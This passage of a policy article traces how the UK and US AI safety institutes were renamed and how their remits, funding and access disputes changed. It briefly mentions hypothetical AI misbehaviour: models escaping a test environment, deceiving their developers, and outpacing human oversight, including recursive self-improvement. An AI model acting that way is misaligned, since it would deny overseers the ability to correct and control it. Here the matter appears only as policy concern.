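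The test fits the name "AI Security Institute" if "security" means the security of the country and its networks. The AI was the attacker, so the test did not assess the security of the AI system itself.

### Money, staff and a new department

In mid-2026 AISI said it had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. The government's initial funding for the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, was £100 million. In 2023 the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, as long as the need continued. Without a breakdown by subject, readers can't tell from the total whether money moved from societal research to research on crime or weapons.

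The institute's leaders came from both security and AI safety. Adam Beaumont, interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that intercepts communications. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hogarth chaired the institute before and after the name change, and its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*.

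Responsibility for AISI has moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July 2026 after Andy Burnham became prime minister, announced the move. AISI's current GOV.UK page describes it as "part of the Cabinet Office". The Institute for Government, a think tank, also places responsibility for AI in the Cabinet Office and the new prime minister's office. The footer of AISI's own website still placed it in DSIT in December 2026, although DSIT was by then being broken up.

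AISI is therefore part of the Cabinet Office, and the footer is out of date. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) wrongly dates the new name to January 2025; it was announced in February. It also explains the change as a broader mandate covering both safety and security, but the 2023 plan already included both.

The move also affects Kyle's explanation for leaving out bias. He had told Parliament that his department was handling it elsewhere, but the government is now splitting that department's functions among several others. The fact sheet doesn't mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance, so readers can't tell from it who is responsible for them. The work may still be going on, but it is harder to keep track of across several departments than between two teams in one.

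The government still uses both "safety" and "security" to describe AISI's work. When Jade Leung moved from chief technology officer to vice-chair in September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) referred repeatedly to "AI safety and security".

### The dispute over access in 2026

AISI depends on AI companies to voluntarily let it test their models before release, and most of the leading companies are American. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, wrote that a British official confirmed the report the next day.

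Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. It had announced that only some American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to give partners access. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

An American official told Politico that the White House wanted US systems secured before companies shared the models with partners. This makes sense for a public release, because if a new model can find weaknesses in American networks, defenders need time to repair them before attackers get the model. It is a weaker reason to withhold the models from a small team of testers in an allied government, unless officials feared that the model would leak or that the British would learn about the weaknesses first.

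On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, said that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. AISI may have gone without some models for more than those 17 days, because Anthropic had begun withholding them before the request became public.

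The dispute shows a limit of presenting AI testing as national security. In 2023 the institute's mission was to reduce unwelcome surprises for "the UK and humanity", an aim two countries can share fairly easily. If each country instead tests models mainly to protect itself, each has a reason to want them first. But the White House might well have made the same request of an AI Safety Institute, since the reason it gave was that the developers were American. Reuters still described AISI's work with the models as "safety testing".

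The reversal removed the administration's objection but didn't give AISI a right to test anything. A developer can still refuse, and AISI's December results for the two OpenAI models don't by themselves prove that it had access to them before release.

### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about companies using AI to build their next models. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They said they were highly uncertain about this, and they were also unsure whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

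Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He said that humans had to remain in control of AI, and credited his predecessor Rishi Sunak with establishing "the AI Security Institute", though it was called the AI Safety Institute when Sunak founded it. The passages he read were about the risk that the institute had called loss of control in 2023, and didn't mention terrorists, criminals or foreign governments.

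Burnham offered four principles for international talks during the UK's coming presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. People should be able to control AI at every level and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how well developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories. Governments and developers should aim to make AI as beneficial as possible.

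Burnham also discussed security in the more familiar sense in the same session, telling the committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also wanted the most powerful models to be available to "good actors" and kept from bad ones.

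## What have the United States and other governments done with the two words?

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the UK's AI Safety Summit. In June 2025, less than four months after the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name, the American government replaced "Safety" with "Standards" and "Innovation". It changed the name again in autumn 2026.

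### Vice President Vance in Paris

The Trump administration made clear its dislike of the word "safety" at the AI Action Summit in Paris. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety", which he said had been the title of an earlier conference. He wanted to talk about "AI opportunity". According to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, he added that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

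Vance objected mainly to what governments did in the name of safety. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported that he warned too much regulation could cripple the industry. But The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open Forward Looking AI Agenda* (2025) quoted him as saying he didn't mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". In the same speech he promised to protect American AI and computer chips from theft and misuse, which many people would call AI security.

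The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). The UK didn't sign either, partly because it thought the text did too little about national security.

The organisers of the American delegation had left out the AI Safety Institute's staff. A week later Axios reported that the administration planned to dismiss many of them, along with hundreds of other recent recruits at NIST, the institute's parent body. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was new. Axios couldn't tell whether officials objected to their work or chose them because they were the easiest to fire.

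### The consortium agreement of March 2025

NIST also ran the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations that helped it develop ways of measuring AI. In early March 2025, NIST sent members a new version of their research agreement. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, EMEA Tribune's repost of a Wired report, describes the changes. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also dropped a request for tools to trace where content comes from and to label synthetic content. Instead, it asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

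The earlier agreement had encouraged work on models that discriminate by gender, race, age or economic inequality, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. So NIST still wanted researchers to look for bias, but a different kind. The British government, by contrast, told its institute not to work on bias.

Biometric Update describes the three terms as deleted from the scientists' objectives, which makes a revised list of skills sound like a larger change. The list influences who joins and what they offer to do, but it doesn't stop members from studying accidents. The new wording is good evidence of what officials wanted to be seen asking for, but weaker evidence of what members worked on.

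### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Officials had not ruled out the word "safety" a few days before they renamed the AI Safety Institute. On 27 May 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said people wanted a place to go and ask, "Is this a safe model?" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Two days later Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to keep the word in the new name. On 3 June Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

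In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". He then promised that American AI systems would remain "secure to our national security standards". He therefore rejected some of what had been done in the name of national security but kept national security as the centre's main test.

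The department gave CAISI six tasks:

- help write guidelines for improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and test for abilities that may threaten national security
- assess American and adversary AI systems, the use of foreign systems and the state of international competition
- look for vulnerabilities, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems
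- coordinate testing with other parts of the government, including the military and intelligence agencies
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"

The first task is system security and the second is national security. The fourth involves both, because a backdoor in a Chinese model is a weakness in the model and may help a foreign government. CAISI's name contains neither "safety" nor "security", but "security" would have described these tasks well.

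The department told CAISI to concentrate its national security tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control isn't among the examples, although the British institute kept it. "Such as" allows for other risks, and a model that breaks out of a test environment would arguably be a demonstrable one. But an official could also cite the sentence to limit the centre to weapons and hacking.

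Supporters of the old institute were mostly relieved, which was reasonable because a few months earlier they had expected mass dismissals. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Bills in Congress have also proposed other names for the institute. In February 2025 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, planned to reintroduce a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. By June 2026 he was sponsoring a different bill, which would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, replacing "Standards" with "Security" but keeping the initials. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026),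 the House science committee approved the bill unanimously.

| Date | Name | Status |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | Official until June 2025 |
| February 2025 | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Obernolte's proposal |
| May 2025 | Center for AI Safety and Leadership | The administration's plan, abandoned within days |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Official until autumn 2026 |
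| June 2026 | Center for AI Security and Innovation (CAISI) | In a bill approved by a House committee |
| Autumn 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Official in December 2026 |

The committee argued more about money than about the name. Congress had given the centre up to $10 million for 2026, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte called that insufficient and suggested $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the work would cost.

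### The consortium loses the word too

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. The consortium was originally meant to support "safe and trustworthy AI", according to The National. NIST now wanted it to focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI technology.

Some of its six task groups still study safety or security under other names. NIST restarted a group on chemical and biological security. Another group covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack, so it deals with both accidents and adversaries. That group's full name begins with "Bias Effects", although NIST had removed "AI fairness" from the members' agreement a little over a year earlier.

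This is hard to compare with the consortium's earlier work. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so its work may have changed a great deal or hardly at all under the new name.

CAISI also did what an engineer would recognise as safety work, on failures that need no attacker. *AI Incident Management*, a May 2026 presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), discussed how the government should prepare for AI incidents. It started from the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for planning to keep the damage to critical services small "if systems fail".

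### The executive order of June 2026

The administration became much more involved in AI testing after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order has "security" in its title and never uses the word "safety".

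The order set up a voluntary arrangement for the most capable models:

1. Officials develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides.
3. If the model crosses the threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
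4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can repair their systems before attackers get the model.

An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

"Security" in the order covers all three common senses of the word. Officials are to protect American AI from theft, defend the country from hostile states and criminals, and use AI to find flaws in ordinary software. But the threshold for the scheme depends only on hacking ability, so a model that is poor at hacking would not meet it, even if it could give expert help with a biological weapon or deceive its own developers.

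The order doesn't mention CAISI either, so it gives the centre no role of its own, even though CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with developers. The NSA decides which models qualify, and NIST's director advises through the Commerce Department.

Under one clause, the section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, an online journal on national security law, explains that the president couldn't lawfully have created one by this order anyway. He would have needed authority from Congress, under either a new law or an existing one, and the order cites no such authority.

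### Anthropic withdraws two models

The government can also stop a release with export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, probably because Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality. Both models became available again on 1 July.

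On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a wide release.

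### Why some people call this licensing

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result de facto licensing, meaning licensing in practice though not in law. Adam Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He gives his reasons at length in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

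Conner argues that the administration now decides what standards frontier models must meet, who may have them early and when they can go on sale, as a licensing authority would. No single step amounts to a licence, but each strengthens the others. After the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order. Conner calls the export controls an "implicit threat" to every later model.

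The argument has support outside the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had also predicted that the voluntary scheme would become compulsory in practice, and treated the events of June as proof. Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that people had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggested that it wasn't.

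Conner also calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order's clause on licensing. This slightly overstates the conflict, because the clause only limits how people may read one section of the order, and the Commerce Department used separate powers. The difference matters in court, where Anthropic would have had to challenge the export controls rather than the order.

A better objection is that licensing normally involves rules that apply to everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic "arbitrary" and says it came after the release. It suggests that the administration was more angry with the company, which had tried to restrict military uses of Claude, than frightened of the model. If that is right, the June action was closer to punishment than to licensing. Conner also takes the feud seriously, but accepts that another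 administration might have acted against Mythos for legitimate reasons.

"De facto licensing" describes June and July 2026 fairly well, because two leading developers couldn't sell their best models freely until the government agreed. It is harder to say how well it describes the months since, because the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the legal group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. In October Conner still didn't know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That last question mattered to the UK, whose institute had just lost early access to some American models.

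The administration that disliked "AI safety" as an excuse for regulation thus controlled releases more tightly than its predecessor. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which used the word "safe" prominently, placed only two main kinds of duty on AI and cloud companies, and Conner considers both small by comparison.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

At the end of September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI soon afterwards.

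Trump's order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. That would include a program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, whereas AI researchers use the term for systems far beyond human ability. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found departments using both "AI" and "Super Intelligence" on the same web page. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has a new title but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

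NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the six tasks of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI is still the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, and it still concentrates on hacking, biology, chemistry and foreign models. A foreign researcher could easily conclude from the new name, however, that the United States had opened a centre for controlling superhuman machines.

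One project has continued under three names. In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute agreed to test AI models with the company Scale AI, and in October 2026 the partnership produced its first benchmark, DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem contains 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised a question might be dangerous. Under the UK's 2023 definitions this is AI safety research, because it concerns harm people could do with a model, but the American government chose chemistry as a national security subject.

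The centre has a lot to test, but little money and unstable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that this could lead officials to soften the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more influence and money.

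By August the centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how individual AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. It still publishes other documents. NIST lists a CAISSI draft on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things, open for comment until February 2027, and advice on handling incidents that occur while developers train and test models. These documents explain how to test a model but don't identify which models did badly.

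### Institutes in other countries

Most of the governments that set up similar bodies called them safety institutes. The table gives the names they chose at the start.

| Place | Name at launch | Remit |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Methods and guides for evaluating AI, with a list of concerns that includes fairness, privacy and security |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Research on the risks of advanced AI, by universities and government scientists |
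| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Evaluating risks, technical research and policy, at a state electronics laboratory |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Testing, safer model design and checks on AI-generated content, at a university centre |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, 2025 | Research through a network of universities, with attention to Indian languages and conditions |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced in 2025 | Monitoring and testing advanced AI, and advising regulators on risks and harms |
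| European Union | European AI Office, 2024 | Enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |

These names fit the remits only if "safety" is understood broadly. None of the six national institutes confines itself to accidents, and Japan's evaluation guide lists security as one part of AI safety. Japan's institute, whose Japanese name borrows the English word "safety" as *sefuti*, sits in a government agency that also works on information security. The institute's framework for responding to AI incidents builds on a NIST guide to computer security incidents, but adds ways to observe and contain an AI system because the older guidance doesn't cover "uncontrollable abnormal behavior".

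The European AI Office is the European equivalent of an AI safety institute, though its name contains neither "safety" nor "security". It has more legal power than any of the six. It supervises developers under rules with separate duties on safety and security, while the others mainly do research and give advice.

Canada's institute uses the abbreviation CAISI, in which the S stands for "Safety". From June 2025 until autumn 2026, another North American body used the same abbreviation but did not have "Safety" in its name.

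Australia's government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, after the British and American governments had dropped the word "safety", which is evidence against a general retreat from it. Germany has established what LawAI, a legal research organisation, calls in English an "AI Security Institute". If the institute's German name uses *Sicherheit*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", someone chose "Security" for the translation.

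### The international network and the summits

Governments agreed to connect these bodies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November, with ten members including the United States, the UK, Japan and the EU. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then the old name did not fit some members, since the British and American institutes had dropped "Safety" from their names and the EU had never had an institute.

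The new name describes the network's methods but doesn't specify what its members are measuring. Members can compare ways of testing a model without agreeing on whether the results belong to safety or security. The name is accurate for that work, since the network has published advice on measuring and evaluating AI. But it doesn't show that the network began as a response to the dangers of advanced AI.

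The summits went through a similar change:

| Date | Place | Name |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, UK | AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | Seoul, South Korea | AI Seoul Summit |
| February 2025 | Paris, France | AI Action Summit |
| February 2026 | New Delhi, India | AI Impact Summit |

"Safety" disappeared from the summits' title after the first one, well before Vance complained about it, but the subject remained prominent in Seoul, where leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish how they would handle severe risks. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted both the British and Korean meetings as safety summits and welcomed Vance's speech in Paris as a needed change of direction.

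The summit names "Action" and "Impact" are broad enough to cover almost anything a host wants to discuss, including jobs, investment and access to AI in poorer countries. Safety became one subject among many but stayed on the agenda. Bengio's group kept "Safety" in the title of its *International AI Safety Report*, publishing one edition shortly before the Paris summit and the next shortly before the New Delhi summit.

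## What does the choice of word signal about priorities?

A government can remove "safety" from an institute's name, as hosts removed it from the summits' titles, and still keep much of the work. Renaming an institution is easy, so a new name alone is weak evidence of what the institution will do. People still drew firm conclusions from the British and American renamings of 2025. Some thought the new British name simply described the institute more accurately. Others suspected that the British government wanted to drop work on bias, please American politicians who disliked the word "safety", or bring AI companies closer to the armed forces. More than one of these explanations may be true, since ministers and officials can support the same name for different reasons.

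### A more accurate name or a smaller agenda

Peter Kyle said the new name fitted what the institute already did. In his letter to the Commons science committee, he also pointed to a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security. That trend is a good reason to study weapons and hacking more, but it has no bearing on whether the institute should also study bias.

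The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had asked for an "expansive" definition of AI safety in 2023, was disappointed by the announcement, as journalist Mark Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, accepted that national security was an essential duty of government and praised fast action on crime. But he said the government "appears to be pivoting away from ‘safety’ towards ‘national security’". He said it had removed bias from the renamed institute's scope after promising to address it there, and he couldn't tell whether anyone else planned to. He also wanted someone to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

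The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported his warning that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. The newspaper also noted that Rishi Sunak promised in 2023 that the institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones. That promise makes it hard to accept Kyle's claim that the priorities had always been the same.

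Birtwistle feared that the institute might work only on a far narrower set of risks. Its scope narrowed less than that, since it went on studying persuasion and loss of control, but he was right about bias. Kyle's department had other work on bias, but a programme that funds remedies probably can't test frontier models before their release, as AISI could. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the narrower scope gave people affected by AI fewer ways to challenge it.

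The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made a different criticism in its statement *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the plane is sound. An AI system could fail in an electricity grid or on a battlefield without any criminal being involved. This criticism applies more to the word "security" than to Kyle's plans, which included risks from the models themselves.

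The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) argued that the institute had been too narrow even before the rebrand. It called for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI. So some critics wanted more attention to AI's harms, while others wanted more attention to its uses.

### A name that hostile politicians could accept

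In February 2025, supporters of the American institute expected mass firings, and some defended it in terms the new administration might like. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that abolishing the institute would not make American AI companies more competitive. An article from the think tank Brookings argued that the institute helped innovation and should therefore become a permanent part of President Trump's AI plans.

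People in this position might lose little by giving up the word "safety" if doing so saved the work. The Center for AI Policy said that copying the British name would be "fine" if the American institute kept working on both misuse and technical faults. It also observed that some people had come to include emotional harm, a highly partisan subject, in "AI safety". This broader meaning gave opponents of one part of the field a reason to attack the term for all of it.

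Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, took a similar view of the British change. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said, according to MacKenzie in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

None of this shows that British ministers chose "security" to protect safety research. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) offers a less flattering explanation, that the UK moved away from AI safety to align itself with American priorities. Kyle spoke three days after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, which supports this explanation. But the British government gave its own reasons for not signing the Paris declaration, including a lack of "practical clarity" about global governance. Whatever the motive, research on misaligned models continued under the new name and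 received more funding.

There is some evidence of continuity in the United States too. Axios reported in May 2025 that an early draft of the announcement gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries.

### A turn towards defence

Heidy Khlaaf, whose 2023 paper objected to applying security tools to safety questions, later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In AI Now's statement on the British renaming, she focused on AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She saw this as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence, just as several large AI companies were announcing national security work.

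Khlaaf warned that this could make the country less secure, partly because an adversary might be able to extract sensitive data used to train the models. She welcomed a possible AISI investigation, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" under "the banner of security" would lead to the systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluators whom industry partnerships couldn't influence.

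The concern about independence is reasonable, because AISI relies on the companies' goodwill for access to their models and so has a reason not to offend them. Its published results on safeguards and hacking haven't looked like easy approvals so far. But those results are about general-purpose models, and they offer little evidence of how well anyone checks a military system built on one.

### What Carvão thought the American name meant

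Paulo Carvão, a technology policy fellow at Harvard and former IBM executive, wrote about the American renaming twice. On 4 June 2025, the day after the announcement, Carvão (2025) partly welcomed the change. He was glad that the administration still wanted AI standards, and thought Congress should give the centre permanent funding and write its mission into law. He also wrote that "security" covers technical and operational matters, while "safety" can include AI's effects on society. He ended by asking whether security would be enough for a safe future.

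A month later he was more critical. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued that the government had chosen speed and competitiveness over long-term risk and public accountability. They pointed out that in March OpenAI had asked for the institute to become companies' single "front door" to the federal government. The Commerce Department then made the new centre the industry's main contact for testing.

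That task is better evidence of the government's priorities than the name, though it doesn't prove that officials were following OpenAI's suggestion. The new name doesn't contain "security" either, so Carvão and his co-authors had to use the centre's tasks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remarks to infer a move from safety to security. They also expected the administration to impose little regulation. Few people would have predicted from the word "Innovation" that, a year later, Lutnick's department would use export controls that took two of Anthropic's models off the market.

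### How an issue becomes a security issue

Researchers in international relations use the term "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They were interested in what people achieve by calling something a security matter, whether or not the danger is real. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes them comparing this to making a bet, giving a promise or "naming a ship", which people do by saying the words.

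Securitisation has several parts:

1. Someone with authority speaks, such as a president or a general.
2. The speaker describes a threat to the survival of something valuable. In the theory this is the "referent object", and it is usually the state.
3. An audience, such as voters or a parliament, accepts the description.
4. The audience then tolerates urgent measures that it would normally reject, such as secrecy or emergency powers.

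Suppose a president says that foreign agents are about to destroy the power grid and asks parliament for permission to detain suspects without trial. *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory* calls this attempt to securitise the grid a "securitizing move", which succeeds only if the audience, here parliament, accepts it. The foreign agents could be real either way, so describing an issue as securitised doesn't mean that anyone invented the threat.

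### Applying the theory to the British renaming

The table applies these steps to Kyle's announcement and his statement to Parliament.

| Step | February 2025 | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A cabinet minister, at a security conference and then in Parliament | Yes |
| Threat | People using AI for weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and perhaps the models themselves | Partly; an engineered epidemic could threaten a country's survival, but fraud couldn't |
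| What needs protection | Citizens, allies, institutions and "our democratic way of life" | Yes |
| Audience | Parliament, allied governments and the public | Unclear; critics accepted the threats but objected to dropping bias |
| Exceptional measures | A crime team, closer work with defence and intelligence bodies, and some secrecy about test results | Mostly no |

Most importantly, Kyle took no exceptional measures, such as asking for emergency powers or restricting what companies could sell. He told Parliament that the government also wanted AI to bring "a new era of prosperity", which is how ministers talk about an industry they hope to encourage.

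Little more than two years after the Bletchley Park summit, the regulatory news service MLex reported that the UK's AI minister saw no need to give the testing body more legal powers. The minister said the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. Someone who believed that AI posed an immediate threat to national survival would be unlikely to wait for things to go wrong. Kyle had made a securitising move, but the government had done little to follow it up.

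### What studies of AI policy found

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) describe cases like this better in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish threat-based securitisation, which identifies an enemy and calls for urgent defence, from risk-based securitisation, which calls for precautions against possible future harm. They examined 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the press, and labelled passages by subject.

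Two of the official texts discussed national security but focused on very different things. The 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, was mainly about a rival, China, which it mentioned 696 times. About 10.7% of its labels were for militarisation and 3.3% for regulation. President Biden's 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI was mainly about managing risks, with 1.6% of its labels for militarisation and 20.3% for regulation.

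Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose which texts to study, so their study can show that both threat-based and risk-based styles exist, but not how common each is. They found more threat-based texts from Trump's first term and more risk-based ones from Biden's, but consider the pattern inconclusive. They prefer the risk-based approach because it fits ordinary lawmaking and international cooperation more easily. They also point out that a selfish measure can help other countries. For example, if the United States makes its companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the weights will also be harder for terrorists to steal.

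Governments that agree on the word "safety" may still be regulating different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, analysed official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China. They scored how often pairs of words appeared within 15 words of each other, from 0 (no more often than chance) to 1 (always together). In the European texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" (0.52), and in the American ones it was "robustness" (0.38). In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was most closely tied to "stability" (0.24).

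Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to make reliable, and China treats it as something that could disturb social order. An agreement on "AI safety" could therefore lead to different procedures in each place, even if all three governments wanted to cooperate.

The data support the European finding better than the American one. Guo and Zhang moved a 15-word window along each text, so each mention of a word normally appears in 15 windows. "Health" appears in 975 windows of the European texts, which suggests about 65 mentions. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows of the American texts, so the strongest American association may rest on one mention. "Stability" appears in 135 windows of the Chinese texts, which suggests about nine mentions.

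*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that the renamings had separate causes but all moved away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release as the main public theme. This describes the speeches of 2025 fairly well but practice less well, because AISI kept testing models before release, and a month after the paper appeared the American government made early access to the models best at hacking a central part of its policy.

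### Was "safety" already a security word?

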